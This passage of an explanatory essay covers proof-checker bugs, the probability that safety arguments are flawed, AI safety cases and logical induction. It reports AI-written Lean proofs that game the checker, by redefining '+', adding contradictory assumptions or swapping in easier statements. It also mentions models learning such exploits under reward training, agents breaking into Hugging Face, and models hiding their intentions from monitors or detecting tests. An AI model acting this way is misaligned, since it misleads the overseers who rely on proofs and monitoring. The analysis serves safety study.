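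Code outside the proof was again at fault in 2026. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with random inputs. Its developers had written it and proved it correct in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

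Chlipala argued that almost any theorem about a program rules out buffer overflows, since an attacker who exploits one can make the program do nearly anything. For example, it would be enough to prove that a route-finding program returns only places on the map. This is a good argument for proving modest properties, but it applies only to the code that the theorem covers.

### Checkers that accept falsehoods

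IronFleet's worst bug was in its build tool, which ran the verifier on each file and read the report. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever the verifier started it. The verifier then printed its usual summary, which listed no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it approved every program, including programs that asserted something false, and produced a runnable file for each. The developers fixed this by changing the order in which the tool looked for the two messages.

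Bugs in a proof checker's kernel, the small program that checks every step, are rarer. Hales had put the number at only a handful for each of the best proof assistants, but in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two in six days. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in finding the bug fixed on 22 July. That bug was not very dangerous, because an attacker needed to run malicious code alongside the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat.

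The bug fixed on 28 July was more serious. Lean (2026) acknowledged that an attacker could exploit it even when people used "comparator", the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how the bug let a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, pass Lean's checks. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

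Running a second, independent checker is the usual protection against such bugs. The main one for Lean, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a week-old version had also accepted the Collatz proof. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both flaws. Two checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake about a proof written in good faith, but a dishonest author can look for a proof that defeats both, as the critics of multiple barriers had predicted a superhuman AI would.

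In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another kind of failure. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, researchers at the security company found a flaw in the function Lean uses to cut pieces out of text, and they used it to make Lean accept a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem. The kernel was not at fault, but a reader who relied on the check marks would still have been wrong.

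More people are now attacking proof checkers, with better tools, so these cases don't necessarily mean that the checkers are getting worse. Each reported bug is also one that nobody can use again. But Hales's low figure came from a period when almost everyone who used a proof assistant wanted the right answer.

### When AI writes the proof

AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, as Yudkowsky had hoped, and Trail of Bits mention a vast proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the cost of proving software correct keeps it rare in production, but that language models can speed up the work. Researchers test models on this by giving them a formal specification and asking for a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Even full marks on such a test would not show whether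 the specification was any good.

It's easy to prove the wrong statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" between whole numbers mean multiplication. The second states and proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The file passes Lean's official checking tools, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Lean's kernel correctly checked the statement it received. Another trick is to place contradictory assumptions before a theorem, which makes any conclusion provable. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI-written proofs of this deceptive kind had been rare so far.

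Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned of a subtler problem, in which a language model replaces the original statement with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Neither Rute nor Jones gives a count, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

Training could make models more likely to exploit flaws in proof checkers. Developers often train models to prove theorems by rewarding them whenever the checker accepts a proof, so a trick that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a real proof. For this reason, one of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects AI systems to learn to exploit flaws in Lean, and thinks this may already have happened.

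The most useful measurements of weak specifications are still those of Fonseca and colleagues. They changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to disable the part that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. They then built a tool that disabled pieces of code at random and ran the verifier again. If a program still passes without a function, the specification never required it. On three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a version that passed without the protection against repeated requests.

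IronFleet's developers confirmed the finding but denied that it was a bug. As they understood it, the property they had proved did not require each request to be carried out exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to say so. People who agreed about every step of the proof therefore disagreed about what it was supposed to guarantee. The other specification bug was clearly a mistake. One of Chapar's test programs was meant to check that a photo was present once a post had been uploaded, but it checked the post instead, so the check could never fail.

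Proofs that took little effort to produce would help to find such problems, because engineers could run tests that need thousands of verification attempts. In the 2017 talk *How can you trust formally verified software*, the chip designer Arm recommended using each specification for several purposes, which gives more people a chance to notice its errors. Chlipala points out that some specifications can drop out of the trusted base. If engineers prove a theorem about a processor and its software together, the description of the processor's instructions becomes an intermediate step, and a serious error in it will show up when they try to complete the proof.

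People still have to judge the top-level specification by comparing it with what they want. That is feasible for a compiler or an infusion pump, where engineers can agree that a wrong output or an overdose is a failure. Yang and colleagues could also compare several compilers for the same language, but nobody has several independent formal accounts of what people would want if they knew more.

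## The chance that the safety argument is itself flawed

When an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, readers should also ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. That probability is above zero, since published proofs and verified programs have contained errors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about risks that are very unlikely but could kill a great many people, expresses this point as a formula.

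A risk report gives the probability of harm on the assumption that its own argument is sound. But the harm could happen with a sound argument or with a flawed one. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up, and by the definition of conditional probability each is a product:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The hospital's calculation about its pump model had the same form, but an argument with a correct model can still be unsound if it contains an arithmetic error.

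In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader estimates only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

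A proof that harm is impossible makes the first term zero but does not change the second. Replacing a sound bound of 1 in a million with a full proof would therefore lower the total by at most 1 in a million.

A flawed argument could also overstate the risk. If a report puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw hardly changes the figure in either direction. But when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any estimate a reader might use instead is higher.

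### The pump's real figure

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for the infusion pump's bound is flawed, and that a pump with a flawed argument has a 10% chance of causing a dangerous overdose within the year. Then

P(overdose) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the stated bound. A 10% chance may sound high. But if someone confused two units and set the limiter ten times too high, very little would stand between the AI and an overdose.

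Tightening the bound to 1 in a billion would take a great deal of work and reduce the total risk by about 0.1%, while halving the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would halve the total risk.

The hospital would never observe a rate of 1 in 1,000. A million pumps relying on the same argument would cause at most about one overdose a year if the argument is sound and about 100,000 if it is not, so the average of about 1,000 describes neither case. A flaw this bad would show up quickly. If the overdoses it caused were independent, 50 pump-years without one would reduce the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.005%. A flaw that caused one overdose in 10,000 pump-years could stay hidden for much longer, and nobody can collect this kind of evidence about a harm that can happen only once, such as the end of the world.

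### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. For the pump, parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of k, the clearance rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the drug really spreads evenly through a single volume of fluid. Ord and colleagues found this division too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculation and failures of the background theory. For example, trying several values of k will not reveal a dropped minus sign.

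They divide soundness into three conditions: the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M), and the calculation is correct (C). They treat the calculation as independent of the other two, so

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. If the three conditions in the pump's safety argument had probabilities of 99.9%, 99.4% and 99.7%, the chance of a flaw would be about 1%.

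Each of these failures has happened. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Checking his work could not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity also heats the Earth.

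### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues began their rough estimate of P(flawed) with retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since papers can contain serious mistakes that nobody notices.

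Ord and colleagues estimated the rate of calculation errors from hospital drug charts, where people do simple sums and a mistake can kill. Across several studies, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They assumed that risk analysts are better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and thought 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable estimate. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

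None of these figures comes from safety arguments, which may get more scrutiny than an average biomedical paper but may be written by people who want a particular answer. Many flaws are also harmless, as Taussky-Todd found when she corrected Hilbert's papers. The formula accounts for this through P(harm | flawed), which is harder to estimate than the rate of flaws.

### The Large Hadron Collider

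The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Before it started running, some people worried that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A team of physicists argued in 1999 that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

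Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The risk from a flaw would then exceed the stated bound unless the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, was less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether planet-destroying disasters were common or rare. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they arrived at a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, much lower than the original bound. Ord and colleagues fairly cite this case as evidence that experts miss flaws, though here the flaw did not mean that there was more danger.

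Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this in 2008 and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were 1 in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also 1 in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

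Ord and colleagues calculated how confident people would need to be in the collider's safety, without claiming to know the real probability of disaster. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, a limit they chose only for illustration, then P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed) could be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good had a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

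A physicist could reply that 0.15% is too high, because an error in the report would not create a black hole. The collider would still have to make one that didn't decay and that grew fast enough to matter. This seems a good reply to mere doubt about the report, but it is another argument about physics and needs the same checking. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but anyone alive to read about it would have observed this however high the risk was.

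### The engineers' worst case

Nuclear engineers had already faced this problem at Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, and regulators accepted the system on that basis.

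In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall reasoning that went roughly like this: we are fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so if we claim only 1 in 1,000, we can treat that figure as true. They ask when this is justified.

Suppose an expert has doubt x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails with probability exactly y whenever the expert is right, and fails every time whenever the expert is wrong. Then

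P(failure) = y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the argument-failure formula with P(harm | flawed) set to 1. To claim 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, the expert needs x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x ≤ 0.001, so x, the doubt about the stronger claim, can be at most 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.09%. The informal reasoning at Sizewell B would therefore have required 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

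The resulting bound on the probability of failure can never be lower than the doubt about the safety argument. Aviation authorities have required some flight-critical systems to have a probability of failure of no more than 1 in a billion per hour. Bishop and colleagues left open whether their result extends to hourly rates, but if it does, treating such a figure as true would require the doubt to be less than 1 in a billion.

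They admit that this is too strict to be useful when an expert has only an initial judgement. It becomes less strict as the system works without failing, because a system that always fails would have failed its first test. The worst case is then a system that could have worked without failing so far but is still unreliable enough to matter. For an initial claim that y is 0.0005, they calculated the following worst-case probabilities of failure.

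| Uses without a failure | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

The figures approach 0.0005 but never go below it, unless the expert also allows some chance that the software has no faults. If the expert starts out 99% confident in the claim and 90% confident that the software is perfect, the worst case falls to 0.00008 after 100 uses. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging that a simple, formally verified program might be perfect than judging that a complicated, faulty one will fail extremely rarely. If so, a proof is useful in a probability calculation even when nobody is certain of it.

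All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

### When a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues' main remedy is a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

Suppose each of the pump's cartridges holds less than VL of the drug, where V is the volume of fluid in which the drug spreads and L is the dangerous concentration. Even if a whole cartridge emptied at once into a patient with none of the drug in their blood, the concentration would stay below L. This argument doesn't use the limiter or the clearance rate k, so it still holds if the engineers got either wrong. But both arguments use V and L, so both could fail in a frail patient with much less fluid.

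The table shows the chance of an overdose per million pump-years, using the earlier figures. This assumes that each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that half of that chance comes from a single mistake that would defeat every argument.

| Number of arguments | All flaws independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | about 11 | about 500 |
| 3 | about 1 | about 500 |

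With a shared mistake, the third argument is almost worthless. Checking V would be a better use of the engineers' time.

Giddings and Mangano's LHC analysis, for example, makes three arguments that support one another. They argued first that, under several physical theories, any tiny black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't decay, it probably couldn't shed its electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays should already have produced equally dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, a black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument is especially valuable because it relies partly on observed stars, while the first two depend more on current theory. But the same two people wrote all three, so a habit of thought or a wish for a particular answer could affect them all.

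Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. Others who start from the original model will catch errors in arithmetic but may well miss an error in the model.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from older safety-critical industries. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how much confidence such an argument could support for an advanced AI system.

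One small part of a published safety case about cyberattacks claims that, if criminals used the AI for a new kind of attack, its developer could detect this and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more, and shutting the system down within one more. Counting the supporting assumptions, this argument has seven parts, and all of them must hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each part needs about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

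With more modest made-up figures, such as 60% confidence that the developer would detect every new attack within a day, multiplying the probabilities gave 20% confidence in the claim, while adding up the doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the parts are independent, but adding up the doubts doesn't, as with the pump's three faults. The detection, the update and the shutdown might all depend on the same team and budget, so one bad quarter could affect all three.

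With both methods, adding a relevant but uncertain step to the argument always lowers the result, so a careful safety case can score worse than a careless one that leaves the step out. Barrett and colleagues think a developer might get higher confidence by making a weaker claim, such as that the probability of a given amount of harm is below some figure, than by claiming that there is no risk. Guaranteed-safe AI makes this trade. Barrett and colleagues found reliable numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them improved the argument. They recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, and cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

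Companies have since begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

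OpenAI's guidelines rely heavily on individual vetoes. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Having several reviewers helps less if they all rely on the same test results instead of looking for different mistakes, and the reviewers the article names all hold senior posts inside the company.

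The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested. This matters for Bishop and colleagues' calculation because a failure-free record is much weaker evidence if the system behaves differently during tests.

By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the company's new processes. The post also describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. But monitoring works best when a model writes down its intentions as it reasons. A model that learned to leave them out could weaken both the monitoring and any evidence of its good behaviour that came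 from reading its reasoning.

### Doubts about the doubt

The correction can itself be wrong, and so can any correction to it. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, including their own. But even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take a report's figure of 1 in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million brings the total to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

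This reply covers only one direction of error, since the engineers' correction might also be too small. But if they think the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, they can use 2% in the formula. Further doubts about those figures may change the 2%, but the engineers never need more than a single number.

Others object that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. This answer is harder to apply to a new technology with a speculative mechanism for disaster, which is the kind of case people disagree about.

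The most serious objection is that there is no agreed way to estimate P(flawed). Barrett and colleagues asked language models to play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a figure.

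For some decisions a rough range is enough. If the chance of a flaw in the pump's argument is anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance of an overdose given a flaw is still 10%, the risk is between 100 and 10,000 in a million. The hospital doesn't know where in that range the risk falls, but it knows that 1 in a million is too low to plan with. The range is much less helpful for choosing between two pumps.

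Better estimates would need records of how often past safety claims failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong assessments made before operation can be. Strigini (2023) proposed studying the record of past failures for each kind of system and claim, and borrowing from mature fields such as aviation. In 2025 he still described expensive safety analyses as "so often wrong". Aviation and nuclear power have decades of claims to compare with outcomes, whereas AI developers have only just started writing safety cases.

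## Logical uncertainty and logical induction: probabilities for unproved statements

Some of the doubt about a safety argument is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already determines but that nobody has worked out. Anyone with enough time could check whether a long calculation contains a dropped minus sign, so an engineer who puts the chance of such a mistake at 0.3% is unsure only because nobody has finished checking.

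MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of logical uncertainty because proof alone could not guide an AI. Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI would prove each change to its own code safe before making it. But an AI that sets a drug dose every hour can't wait a year to find the proof it needs. In a comment that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher still expected any artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, to face problems that require managing uncertainty "in the face of heavy deductive limitations".

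### An uncomputed digit of π

MIRI's main work on the problem is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). *Logical Induction* describes two reasons someone might be unsure what a computer running a known program will output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, so they have to look at the coin because thinking will not help. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case they have all the information they need and lack only the time or patience to use it.

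Probability theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss well, but it has no place for uncertainty about a digit of π. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and so does "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". The probability of φ must then be at least that of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning makes its probability 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit could sensibly say "about 10%", but that answer breaks the rules of probability.

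The usual defence of those rules fails here too. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks them would accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can always win money from someone who bets on it at 10%. By that standard, rationality requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out this problem by 1950.

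### Earlier proposals

In 1964 Haim Gaifman described the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to logical statements. Every theorem has probability 1 and every contradiction 0, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. These conditions, called coherence, describe where a reasoner should end up after thinking forever. They also require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing this rule until somebody has proved the implication, but his proposal leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

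A program could eventually become certain of every theorem by giving every statement a probability of 0, searching through all possible proofs, and changing a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But until it proved a theorem, it would be certain that the theorem was false. Its final probabilities would also be incoherent, because any statement the axioms can't settle would stay at 0, and so would its negation. Abram Demski proposed a much better method in 2012. Its probabilities are computable, become coherent in the limit, and never rule out a consistent set of axioms that a program can list.

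Gaifman had also wanted a reasoner to generalize, so that its confidence in a statement about every x approaches 1 as it checks more and more cases and all of them hold. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities in 2013 that met this and other requirements, but Will Sawin and Demski showed in the same year that no program can even approximate them. Their result applies to any probabilities that generalize in Gaifman's way, satisfy a weak form of coherence and avoid certainty about unproved statements. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) similarly reports that no probability function in a class named after Gaifman and Marc Snir can be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed.

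Two other problems came from MIRI's interest in machines that reason about themselves. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others studied probabilities for statements about those same probabilities, which can lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein pointed out in 2015 that an AI choosing between actions may have to ask what would happen if its program produced an output that it doesn't in fact produce. The supposition is contradictory, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians still give sensible answers to such questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false.

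These proposals explained much about a reasoner's final beliefs but much less about why one set of probabilities is better than another while the proofs are still missing.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n, an algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each statement φ, with all but finitely many prices equal to 0. One share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 25 cents means a probability of 25%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and by day n it might, for example, have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

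Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that, on day n, writes down how many shares of each statement it will buy or sell at every possible price. It must finish within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n², which rules out strategies that take 2ⁿ steps. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump from buying to selling.

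Shares in an unproved statement have no agreed value, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world labels each statement true or false in a way that fits the theorems proved so far, under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until somebody computes a digit of π, it is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others. A plausible world may contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet.

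A trader "exploits" the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, states the same condition in terms of a trader with "finite risk tolerance" who earns unbounded profits. The condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it considers only bookmakers with limited computing time.

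A trader can profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. If somebody then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither statement can be proved from the axioms.

The criterion also allows a trader to make a lot of money. A trader that gains $1 million and then stops has not exploited the market, because its gains have an upper limit.

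### Overpriced sevens

Let sₙ be the statement that the 10ⁿ-th digit of π is a 7, and suppose the market prices every such statement at 20 cents until somebody computes the digit. The price is too high if about one in ten of these digits is a 7, which mathematicians expect but have not proved. The example assumes this frequency, and also that neither the traders nor the prices give any hint of which digits are 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions that grow far faster than 10ⁿ, where the second assumption is easier to accept.

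A trader can sell one share of s₁, collect 20 cents and wait for the digit. If the digit is a 7, the trader owes $1 and has lost 80 cents. Otherwise it keeps the 20 cents. Its average gain is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 cents

It then does the same with s₂, s₃ and so on. After 1,000 digits it has made about $100, and its gains have no upper limit. A run of 7s early on could put it in debt, but the debt has a limit because the average gain is positive. This trader exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

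The trader has to wait for each digit to be computed before selling the next share. If it sold one share a day instead, unsettled shares would accumulate much faster than anyone could compute the digits. There would always be a plausible world in which all those digits were 7s, and the trader's loss in that world would grow without limit.

The same strategy gains an average of at least 1 cent per sale against any price that keeps returning to 11 cents or more. A trader can likewise profit by buying if the price keeps falling to 9 cents or less. This works for any margin, however small, so the price in a logical inductor has to approach 10 cents.

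A simplified market with only two traders shows how the price gets there. The first trader puts the probability at 20% and starts with $99. The second puts it at 10% and starts with $1. At price p, a trader with wealth w and probability b buys

w(b − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares, or sells them if this number is negative. Purchases match sales when p is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by wealth, which at the start is 0.199. If each hundred digits include ten 7s, the second trader gradually takes the first trader's money.

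| Digits settled | Second trader's share of the money | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.199 |
| 100 | 28% | 0.172 |
| 200 | 94% | 0.106 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.100 |

Neither trader ever changes its estimate. The price moves because the trader with the better estimate has more and more money to bet.

### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the logical induction criterion, whatever process supplies the theorems.

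The algorithm first lists every possible trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. On day n, it runs each trader's program until the limit. If the program produces a valid set of orders by then, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise, that trader does nothing. One new trader joins the market each day.

Next the algorithm limits each trader's losses with a budget. If a trader with a budget of $b places orders that could lose more than $b in some plausible world, the algorithm scales them down. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget and combines all these versions into one "trading firm", where trader number k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink so quickly that the firm can never lose more than $2, even though it eventually includes every trader.

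The last step is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. This is circular, because the firm's orders depend on the prices and the prices are supposed to depend on the orders. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so every trader should buy, and false otherwise, so every trader should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. But orders must change continuously with the price, so the trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

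To show that such prices exist for all statements at once, the proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices, any statement the firm would still buy already costs $1, and any it would still sell already costs nothing, so it can't profit from either. The algorithm approximates these prices by trying one set of fractions after another until the firm's trades on day n would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

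Over all days, the firm's gains add up to less than $1. If some trader could make unlimited gains with limited losses, then so could the firm, because a fixed share of the firm follows that trader with a budget large enough to cover its losses. Since the firm's gains are limited, no such trader exists.

### What follows from the criterion

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could profit from that forever, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

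For example, the price of every statement converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share at each low and selling it at each high. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense. The prices of theorems converge to 1, the prices of refutable statements converge to 0, and when two statements exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

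A logical inductor can learn to give some true statements high prices before they are proved. Suppose a program for planning doses always keeps the pump's rate within a cap, but nobody can prove this in general. Anyone can prove it for a single input by running the program, though the run may take centuries. Writing out the statements "on input 1 the rate stays within the cap", "on input 2 the rate stays within the cap", and so on takes almost no time. The price that a logical inductor gives the n-th statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the runs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

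If the axioms don't prove the general statement that the pump's rate stays within the cap on every input, its price converges to something below 1, even though every single case is true. This happens because the method is computable, and Sawin and Demski's result rules out Gaifman's kind of generalization for computable methods. The engineers would care most about the general statement.

Prices also come to reflect relations between statements. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the prices in each later group will add up to about 3, even when nobody can tell which three are true.

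A logical inductor is also calibrated in the sense that, among the statements it prices at about 80% on the day in question, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it may not. Their statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π decides whether a whole cluster is true. Pricing each statement at 50% is then reasonable, but the prices will look badly calibrated for long periods, because a billion statements in a row may all be true or all be false. An infusion pump whose faults arrive together in a software update would present the same difficulty.

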